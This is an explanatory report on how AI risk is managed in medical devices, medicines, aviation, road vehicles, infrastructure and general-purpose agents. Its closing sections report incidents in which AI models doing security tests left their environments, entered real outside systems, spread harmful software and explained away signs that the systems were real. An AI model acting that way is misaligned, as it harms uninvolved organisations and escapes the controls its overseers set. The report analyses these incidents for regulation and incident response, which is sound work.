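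ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of preference. Safer design comes first, so the manufacturer retrains the model with added images from before treatment. The model now misses 40 in 1,000, and the risk falls to 0.8 in 1,000. Protective measures in the device come second. The software could move any image that has waited an hour to the top of the queue. The shorter delay might halve the chance that a miss does harm, which would reduce the risk to 0.4 in 1,000.

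Information for users comes last. The manual can warn that an image without a flag may still show a collapsed lung, but this is a weak control because a radiologist with 80 images waiting is unlikely to consult the manual. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a software vendor's summary of the guide, also lists a heavy workload among the causes of overtrust. The manufacturer also has to check that the controls don't create new risks. For example, moving old images up the queue could delay a more urgent one.

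The manufacturer could easily have missed this hazard, because test images from the same hospitals would have shown the same tubes. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) cites a review in which studies that tested models on independent data reported much lower accuracy than those that reused one dataset.

In June 2026 ISO published an international guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, that builds on the American one. Manufacturers should set the model's performance criteria at the start, so that test results can't influence them. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the guide's table of hazards and its guidance on decisions after release, such as when to retrain a model or go back to an earlier version. But NSF finds that the guide rarely specifies how much data is enough or how much drift is acceptable.

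According to ISO's abstract, the guide excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear, since a manufacturer can use a language model as a simple classifier and would then have to decide for itself whether the guide applies. US bank guidance has much the same gap.

### Changing a model after the FDA has authorised it

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation for a significant change to a device. For a model that improves with every new batch of images, this would mean one application after another. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specified future changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024, recommends three parts. For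 the X-ray software, they might look like this:

1. Description of the changes. Once a year, the manufacturer may retrain the model on adult chest X-rays from additional hospitals and scanners. The purpose of the software stays the same.
2. Method for developing, testing and introducing them. Three radiologists label each new image. The manufacturer tests the new version on images that it never used for training. The model must find at least 95% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 90% on images from portable machines, and its false alarms must not increase. If it passes, the manufacturer installs it in two hospitals before the others and tells users what has changed.
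3. Assessment of the impact. Retraining should help with new scanners but could make the model worse on old ones. The manufacturer explains how its tests would detect this, and what several updates in a row could do together.

In the first year, the retrained model finds 97% of collapsed lungs overall and 93% on portable machines, with no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer releases it without a new application.

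In the second year, the new version of the model finds 98% overall but only 88% on portable machines. It is better on average, but the manufacturer can't release it because 88% is below the limit in the plan. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the new version would do worse for some of the patients most at risk. The manufacturer keeps the old version in use, records the failure, and can try again with more portable images. It can't simply lower the limit to 85%, because the limit is part of the plan that the FDA authorised.

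In the third year, a children's hospital wants to use the software. The manufacturer retrains the model on children's X-rays, and the new version detects 96% of collapsed lungs in children. Despite this good result, the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan covers only adults. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

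Under the plan, the manufacturer commits to thresholds years ahead, and a regulator sees them. This is a clear advantage over NIST's framework, which doesn't require thresholds to be set before each test. The plan's weak point is probably the test images. If the manufacturer reuses the same set every year, it will gradually learn which versions do well on that set, and the score will be a less reliable guide to how well the device works on new patients.

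### Ten principles for machine learning

In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The principles closely follow a 2021 list from the American, British and Canadian regulators, which Hill reproduces.

| Principle, in short | For the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Use expertise from several fields throughout the lifecycle | Radiologists and nurses work with the programmers |
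| Follow good software and security practice | An intruder can't reorder the queue |
| Use data that represent the intended patients | The data include untreated patients and portable machines |
| Keep training and test data independent | No patient appears in both sets |
| Choose suitable reference labels | Several radiologists agree on which lungs have collapsed |
| Fit the model to the data and the intended use | A small dataset may call for a simpler model |
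| Judge the people and the AI as a team | The test measures how fast radiologists find urgent cases |
| Test under clinically relevant conditions | The test includes night shifts and blurred images |
| Give users clear, essential information | Users know that the software is for adults only |
| Monitor the model and manage the risks of retraining | Somebody compares flags with final diagnoses every month |

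Of the principles, developers are most likely to neglect the one on teams, because testing a model alone is much cheaper than watching radiologists use it. Hill points out that it isn't always clear how a manufacturer can show that it follows the principles. They are useful mainly as a common starting point for companies that sell in several countries.

### What the FDA has yet to finish

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI devices and how to manage those devices through the lifecycle. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed it among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA had put it on its lower-priority list the year before. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate a reviewer's questions,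 but the final version may differ.

Regulation of generative AI devices is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that draft guidance on the subject is also a priority. The manufacturer of the X-ray software can count its errors because it either flags a collapsed lung or doesn't. Errors are harder to count in a program that writes the whole radiology report, which could describe the lung correctly but put it on the wrong side and invent a fracture.

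### Two EU laws for one device

EU law required risk management for medical devices before the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation requires a continuous process linked to clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale, but prescribes no method, as *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* explains. ISO 14971 is a harmonised standard under this regulation and the related regulation on diagnostic tests.

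The AI Act also applies. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national authorities, and the EU's AI Board published MDCG 2025-6, which answers common questions about how the act and the device regulations apply together. The X-ray software would be high-risk under the act because a notified body must assess it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) stresses that the act doesn't change a device's class under the device regulations.

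Manufacturers can add the act's controls to their existing quality system, technical documentation and monitoring, provided that they meet both laws in full. The maker of the X-ray software would already have most of the risk process. It would have to do more on data bias, automatic logging, human oversight and risks to fundamental rights, because ISO 14971 mainly covers physical harm.

The AI Act's term "deployer" can be confused with the term "user" in device law. GMP Publishing notes that MDCG 2025-6 distinguishes the two. A patient who checks their blood sugar at home with an AI device is a user but not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition of deployer excludes personal use.

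The act also has a version of the change control plan. If the provider describes a change in advance and the original conformity assessment covers it, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. Device law has its own test for significant changes, so the yearly retraining has to pass both tests.

The 2026 amendments gave device makers another year, until August 2028, so the date in MDCG 2025-6 no longer applies. The narrower definition of a safety component won't help the maker of the X-ray software, because the software is itself the device. The maker may benefit more where the Commission lets product rules replace requirements of the act. In December 2025, as part of a separate revision of the device regulations, the Commission proposed leaving the AI requirements for medical devices mainly to device law, as the amendments have now done for machinery.

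### A sepsis predictor in Michigan

A model can do well in its developer's tests and poorly in a particular hospital. A well-known example is an older version of a sepsis predictor from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them were sepsis cases. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false.

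Epic had reported that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, and chance would give 50%. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

The study covers one hospital system, and Epic overhauled the model in 2022, so these results don't describe the current product. They are still a strong argument for local testing. A hospital can run a new model for a few months without sending alerts to staff, and compare its scores with patient outcomes. This takes some work, but much less than responding to 6,000 false alarms.

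### What recalls can tell us

Evidence that AI devices help patients is scarce. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. HealthDay (2026) summarises a later study, which found that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 devices for clinical effectiveness. The two figures are compatible because a performance study can show that software finds collapsed lungs without testing whether patients do better as a result, as an effectiveness study does.

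Recalls show some of what goes wrong after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k), the FDA's main route, which doesn't require prospective tests on people.

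Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. This suggests that testing before release prevents some failures, but manufacturers that skip validation may also be careless in other ways.

A newer study found a weaker link between missing clinical information and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser, Caiani and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43, half of them within 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies were recalled at a 39% higher rate, but the plausible range runs from 16% lower to three and a half times as high, so the data are also compatible with no effect. This result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that missing information was associated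 with a higher chance of recall.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault, so a bad model that nobody monitors can avoid recall. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that more hospitals use their products, so more people can find the faults.

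The case for validation before release is therefore reasonable but not settled. Both studies more strongly support monitoring in the first year or two, when many of the recalls happen.

### Medicines

For medicines, regulators mostly focus on AI used to develop, make or monitor the product. Manufacturers already follow a general guideline on quality risk management, ICH Q9(R1), which applies to AI as it does to any other equipment.

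In July 2025 the European Commission published draft Annex 22, on AI, for its guide to good manufacturing practice. The draft covers models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. Suppose a factory wants a camera system to reject cracked tablets. Under the draft, it would have to:

- describe the intended use and the variations the system will meet, such as different lighting or tablet colours
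- set acceptance criteria at least as strict as the performance of the process that the model replaces
- test the model on data that its developers have not used
- record which features led to a rejection and how confident the model was
- monitor the system for drift and for inputs outside the tested range

The comparison with the old process is also useful because the factory has to measure how many cracked tablets its human inspectors miss, which it may never have done.

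The draft allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and models that keep learning should not be used for critical tasks. This is stricter than the FDA's approach to devices, although a factory could still retrain a model, test it again and install it as a new fixed version. The caution makes sense on a production line, where a single wrong setting can affect every tablet in a batch, but it would also exclude some systems that might do the job better than people.

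In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, and the FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, checks proportionate to the risk, good documentation of data, and monitoring over the lifecycle. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that EMA researchers have also set out research priorities for regulating AI across the lifecycle of medicines.

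The joint principles set no minimum accuracy for a model. A company that wants to use AI to choose the dose for a trial would be wise to consult both agencies before the trial starts, because if a regulator rejects the method afterwards, the patients will already have been through the trial.

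## Aviation, road vehicles and critical infrastructure

A medical device maker sets its own limit for acceptable risk, but an aircraft maker has to meet limits that the regulator sets.

Safety engineers in aviation, the car industry and industrial plants use much the same method. They list the ways a system could fail, classify each failure by its consequences, set a limit on how often it may happen, and show with evidence that the design stays within that limit. This works well for valves and hydraulic pumps, but with learned models it is hard to produce the evidence for the last step.

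### One failure in a billion flight hours

For large aeroplanes, the European and American regulators use roughly these targets:

| Class | What the failure could do | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Give the crew slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| Major | Make it much harder for the crew to cope, or injure some people | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
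| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |

The strictest figure comes from old accident records. Large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their own systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited accidents from all systems combined to one per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each failure once per billion flight hours.

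The last column shows what it would take to demonstrate each rate by testing alone. Suppose a camera system that finds the runway during landing fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, the maker needs that chance to be at most 5%, so λT must be at least about 3. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. A thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to complete the test, and strictly speaking it would have to restart whenever the maker updated the model.

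Simulation is much faster than real-world testing, but it only shows how the model performs in the simulator. If the programmers didn't think to include low sun on a wet runway, for example, the simulation won't test the model in those conditions.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. If two such systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But two models that learned from similar photos may both fail to detect the runway in low sun. If only 1% of one model's failures also affect the other, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit of once in a billion hours.

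Conventional software couldn't pass a test of 3 billion hours either, so regulators require rigorous development instead of a failure probability. The required rigor increases with the consequences of failure, from level D up to level A. Engineers trace the code back to written requirements, and reviewers look for mistakes throughout. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this approach fails for machine learning because training produces the detailed design, which nobody can trace directly to what the system is supposed to do.

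### EASA's levels and learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published its most developed answer so far in a concept paper in March 2024. It classifies AI by how much authority the system has. The examples here are for a hypothetical camera system that detects nearby aircraft:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supplies information | It marks nearby aircraft on the pilot's display |
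| 1B | The system helps the pilot decide | It recommends a turn |
| 2A | The system does tasks agreed in advance, under the pilot's oversight | It makes the turn, and the pilot can override it |
| 2B | The system and the pilot can reassign tasks during the flight | It takes over the speed while the pilot steers |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can step in | It flies a cargo drone that somebody monitors remotely |
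| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Nobody monitors the drone |

A system with little authority can still cause harm. Even at level 1A, a display that leaves out one aircraft could contribute to a collision. EASA therefore also considers how severe a failure would be. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing code to requirements. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as specified on unseen data.

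For the runway camera, the developer would first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. These might be paved runways, daylight and at least five kilometres of visibility. The developer would then collect images that cover the whole domain, including its edges, and keep some for testing. After training the model, the developer would test it on those images and check that it still performs as well on the aircraft's own computer. In service, the system would monitor whether it is still within its domain. At dusk, it would alert the pilots that it is no longer available, and they would land without it.

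EASA accepts that this won't always remove all doubt about how a model works, and expects applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. For example, the runway camera system could check its result against the airport's radio landing signal.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a flight into a precise domain for the model. If a developer forgets to include snow in that domain, the model could pass every test even if none included a snowy runway.

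EASA also limits what a learned model may do. It will initially accept supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, only up to level C on board aircraft. For models that learn from unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Designers can normally use a lower level for parts that back one another up, but EASA doesn't allow this within a machine-learning component. EASA set these limits because experience is scarce and some methods of proof don't exist yet. The limit for supervised models also happens to be about where testing becomes practical, since 100 aircraft could fly the 300,000 hours needed for level C in a year.

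### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed in NPA 2025-07 to turn this approach into formal specifications. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft through aviation law. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that certified systems may not keep learning during operation. The developer must retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

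The specifications will have little force until EASA connects them to the existing rules for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. A second proposal is meant to do this, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was planned for 2026. EASA's September paper doesn't mention the proposal among the agency's recent work. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Comments closed on 12 August.

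SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the detailed industry standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Developers still begin with the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the assessment puts the learned component above level C. The first edition covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training. It leaves out security and human factors, although both matter a good deal for a system that advises pilots.

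The two bodies hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but an early ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. For air traffic control, the August 2025 draft allowed learned models at one assurance level higher than EASA's 2024 paper did. EASA could therefore reject such software even if its supplier had followed the standard.

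### A car that misses a pedestrian

Carmakers have separate standards for parts that break and for parts that work as designed but not well enough, for example when a camera system with no broken parts fails to detect a pedestrian under a large umbrella at night.

A faulty memory chip could alter one of an AI model's parameters. ISO 26262 covers such malfunctions in road vehicles. Engineers assign the hazard one of four integrity levels based on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation occurs, and whether the driver could still prevent a crash. At the highest level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours of operation. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors helps meet this target.

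ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when all the hardware works. For example, a model might miss a pedestrian with an umbrella at night because its training images included hardly any umbrellas. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger the error, in this case darkness and an umbrella, and estimate how often they occur together. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and search for triggers they haven't thought of.

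ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects both standards to the way developers build AI. Engineers turn the aim of not hitting pedestrians into requirements for the model, such as detecting 99.9% of people within 50 metres at night, and for the data, such as a minimum number of partly hidden people in the images. They can then trace a missed pedestrian to missing images. They also combine the evidence on chips, data and tests into one argument that the system is safe enough, and keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road.

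The manufacturer has to choose the 99.9% figure itself. The industry therefore has a numerical target for hardware faults like the broken chip, but none for errors like the one involving the umbrella, which are probably more common in a learned model.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Governments have six months to object to it, so it can't take effect before late December. The other text, a Global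 Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but governments still have to write it into national law.

The proposal for the second text, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after release and report on their safety. The central document is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

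Unlike aviation, which has numerical safety targets, the UN rules on automated driving set no single figure that every vehicle must reach, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the draft. Instead, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. This suits a technology with many kinds of error, but two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

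### Power, water and factories

Infrastructure operators have mostly received advice so far. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

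CISA gives two examples of what can go wrong: a model of an industrial process drifts over time, or AI leads to a safety process being bypassed. Suppose a waterworks uses a model trained on summer data to set the chlorine dose. After a wet autumn the river water is different, so the model's doses are slightly wrong. A separate device stops the pump whenever the dose is too high. If the model keeps triggering the device, a tired operator might switch it off, removing the town's last protection against a dangerous dose.

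NIST plans a more detailed text, a profile of its AI framework for critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in April in *Concept Note*. The profile is meant to address infrastructure's need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. At the waterworks, graceful degradation could mean that the system returns to a fixed dose and alerts the staff when a sensor fails. Determinism makes faults easier to reproduce, but a deterministic model can still give the same wrong dose every time.

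The note also mentions monitoring for conditions outside "verified regions of validity", which are similar to aviation's operational design domain. The note contains no limits or tests yet, and no draft of the profile seems to have appeared by early December. In August, NIST (2026) joined the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, partly through its centre for AI in critical infrastructure, but that work is separate from the profile.

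### What these sectors add to the general frameworks

| | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | Aviation | Road vehicles | Infrastructure guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The organisation | The regulator, by severity | Standards for hardware faults; otherwise the manufacturer argues that the risk is reasonable | The operator, unless other law sets a limit |
| Evidence before use | The organisation judges its own test results | The regulator examines the evidence | A safety case, which an authority reviews in many countries | Testing, without outside approval |
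| Operating conditions | The organisation documents the intended use | The system may work only within a defined domain | The same | NIST plans to address this |

The restriction on operating conditions is the easiest of these to copy. A bank could define the applicants for whom it has tested its loan model and send everyone else to a loan officer. For example, a waiter with seasonal income would get a human decision until the bank had enough data on such cases. The bank could do this without a billion hours of evidence or an answer to the dispute over numerical limits.

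Regulator-set limits are harder to transfer, because aviation can count crashes and has decades of records. Few other users of AI have anything comparable.

### Whether strict proof keeps out useful systems

Suppose a new alert warns pilots in 90 of every 100 landings that would otherwise run off the end of the runway. The alert misses far too many of these overruns to be the only safeguard, but an aircraft with it could well be safer than one without it. Critics of strict proof requirements worry that they would keep such systems out of use. EASA agrees that some uses of AI bring a demonstrable safety benefit.

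It adjusts the evidence it requires to the system's role. If the pilots watch the runway as carefully as before, a missed alert leaves them no worse off than having no system, so the failure is less severe and the developer needs less proof. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerts as a likely first approval. This reasoning holds only while the pilots don't come to rely on the alert, and someone has to check in practice whether they do.

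Approval of more powerful systems may take much longer. In Halldale's article, the head of training at a flight school says EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, though EASA's own statements in the article give no such date. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work.

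Driverless cars are a harder case because there is no driver to fall back on, and conventional software can't recognise pedestrians well enough. Requiring traceable code would effectively ban these cars. Requiring companies to prove safety by driving wouldn't work either. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do at least as well. A large fleet could drive that far in a few years, but it would first need permission to use the roads. It therefore seems reasonable for the UN rules to accept a safety case at the start and require monitoring afterwards, provided that authorities stop a fleet when the results are bad.

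In aviation, EASA says it will revisit its limits as experience grows. A thousand airliners using the same unchanged model could collect enough failure-free hours for level B in ten years, but level A would take 1,000 years. For level A, developers will need something other than failure-free hours, such as a mathematical proof of how the model behaves within its domain, or a conventional system that can safely take over from it.

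## General-purpose models and agents: does a staged lifecycle fit them?

In a staged lifecycle, an organisation builds a system, tests it, releases it and then monitors it. The stages can repeat, but a test result is useful only while the system stays much the same. Testing before release also makes sense partly because the system can't yet harm anyone outside the organisation. General-purpose models and agents may not meet either condition.

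Suppose a software company builds a referral assistant on another company's general-purpose model. The assistant reads doctors' letters and recommends which patients should get a public hospital's scarce specialist appointments, so it would probably be high-risk under the AI Act. The software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Neither can inspect the model, which runs on its developer's servers.

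### A model that somebody else can change

One Tuesday night the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The frameworks divide responsibility for the consequences differently:

| Text | The model's developer | Those who build on the model or use it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Deals with harm it causes or contributes to | Do the same, and use their influence over the developer |
| NIST | Chooses its own outcomes, if it uses the framework at all | Monitor the supplier's model as part of their own system |
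| ISO/IEC 42001 | Agrees with customers who does what, if it follows the standard | Agree with suppliers who does what, and check that purchases meet their own requirements |
| ETSI's security standard | Announces security updates | Test the system before use |
| AI Act | Documents the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it | The software company makes the finished system comply; the hospital follows the instructions |

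In practice, the software company and the hospital have to find out whether the new model still works for referrals, although they know the least about it. The AI Act helps somewhat by requiring a company that supplies part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. The most useful term in that agreement might be a promise to keep the old version running for three months after each update, though a small software company may not have the bargaining power to get it.

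The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also deals with responsibility, but within the developer's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a developer has to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer could fill all four roles without telling a hospital that uses its model about an update.

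### When a change is a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified after release. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose the software company declared that its assistant recognises at least 90% of urgent letters, but with the new model it recognises only 85%. Nobody planned for this and the system no longer performs as declared, so the change is probably substantial. If the assistant instead recognises 93% and still performs as declared in other respects, the change probably isn't substantial. The company can't tell which case applies until it repeats its tests, and it may not know that it has to.

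The company could avoid much of this by describing the change in advance, as medical device makers do in change control plans. For example, it could commit to using a new version only after that version has passed the original tests. But this works only if the developer lets the company choose when to switch.

It is less clear who becomes responsible for a substantial modification. A deployer or other third party can take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or putting its own name on it, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft. Read literally, the rule on modifications could make a model's developer the provider of every high-risk system that an update to the model alters, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended. The EU's AI Office was still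 developing guidelines on the subject in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation.

Under the Commission's draft, a supplier that promotes its system for almost any use also can't keep it out of the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service.

### New permissions for the same model

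An agent can become more dangerous without any change to its model. Suppose the hospital tested the referral assistant on 500 letters and found five serious mistakes, or 1%, when the assistant could only make recommendations and a clerk checked each one. The hospital then lets it book and cancel appointments by itself. The 1% error rate still holds, but at 200 letters a day, about two serious mistakes now take effect daily without anyone checking them first.

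Longer tasks are also more likely to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task with five steps goes wrong about 5% of the time and one with 50 steps about 39% of the time. A hospital that tested only short tasks would badly underestimate the risk of long ones. It also can't test every combination of tools, because ten tools that can each be switched on or off give 1,024 combinations.

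A validation report for an agent should state which tools and permissions the agent had during the test, and its results should apply only to that setup. The existing frameworks allow this. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment after a significant change, but a hospital using the agent decides whether a new permission is significant. The US guidance on bank models does not cover agents. Under the AI Act, a hospital that adds a permission the provider hadn't planned for might be making a substantial modification, and would then become the provider itself.

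### Harm during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The AI company Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

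In all four of Anthropic's cases, a model doing a security exercise entered real outside systems. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left it connected to the internet. In one case, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

One incident in January went unnoticed until Anthropic found it in August. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

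Anthropic initially considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it says its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

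A misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately switched on internet access for its own test of an Anthropic model. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Testers run a model without some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. This makes sense, but it means the model has the fewest controls when people know least about it. The general frameworks treat testing mainly as a source of evidence about risk and give much less attention to the risk of the test itself.

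### Whether the AI Act covers such tests

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes from its scope "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems that serve only scientific research and development. According to recital 25, the aim is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The recital extends the exclusion to research aimed at a product.

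Some lawyers therefore argue that the act doesn't apply to the 2026 incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act's plain wording supports their argument where the model was still unreleased.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The systems that the models entered were real, which is an argument against exempting the tests, but the definition doesn't fit well when the developer believed it was running a simulation. It might better fit a test with deliberate internet access.

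Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as ending at the first deployment, including deployment inside the developer's own company. On this reading, the act may apply to a model that the developer's staff already use in their daily work, even though no customer has access to it.

Lawyers still disagree, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office requested information because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip into January.

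A broad exemption is reasonable for experiments that can't affect outsiders, since paperwork for each one would slow research, including safety research. The incidents show that some tests can affect outsiders. Other laws, such as those against hacking, still apply during testing, but they mostly deal with damage after it has happened.

### Ten practices from three US agencies

In October 2026 three US agencies published advice for this period before release. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also help those that deploy them. (NSA is the National Security Agency, and the text calls AI "SI".) The ten practices are voluntary:

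| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; limit or stop the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

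Some of the detailed advice directly addresses what went wrong in Anthropic's tests. The agencies advise testers to tell the agent which systems it may touch and to restrict network access, if possible to a list of approved addresses. They also advise testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

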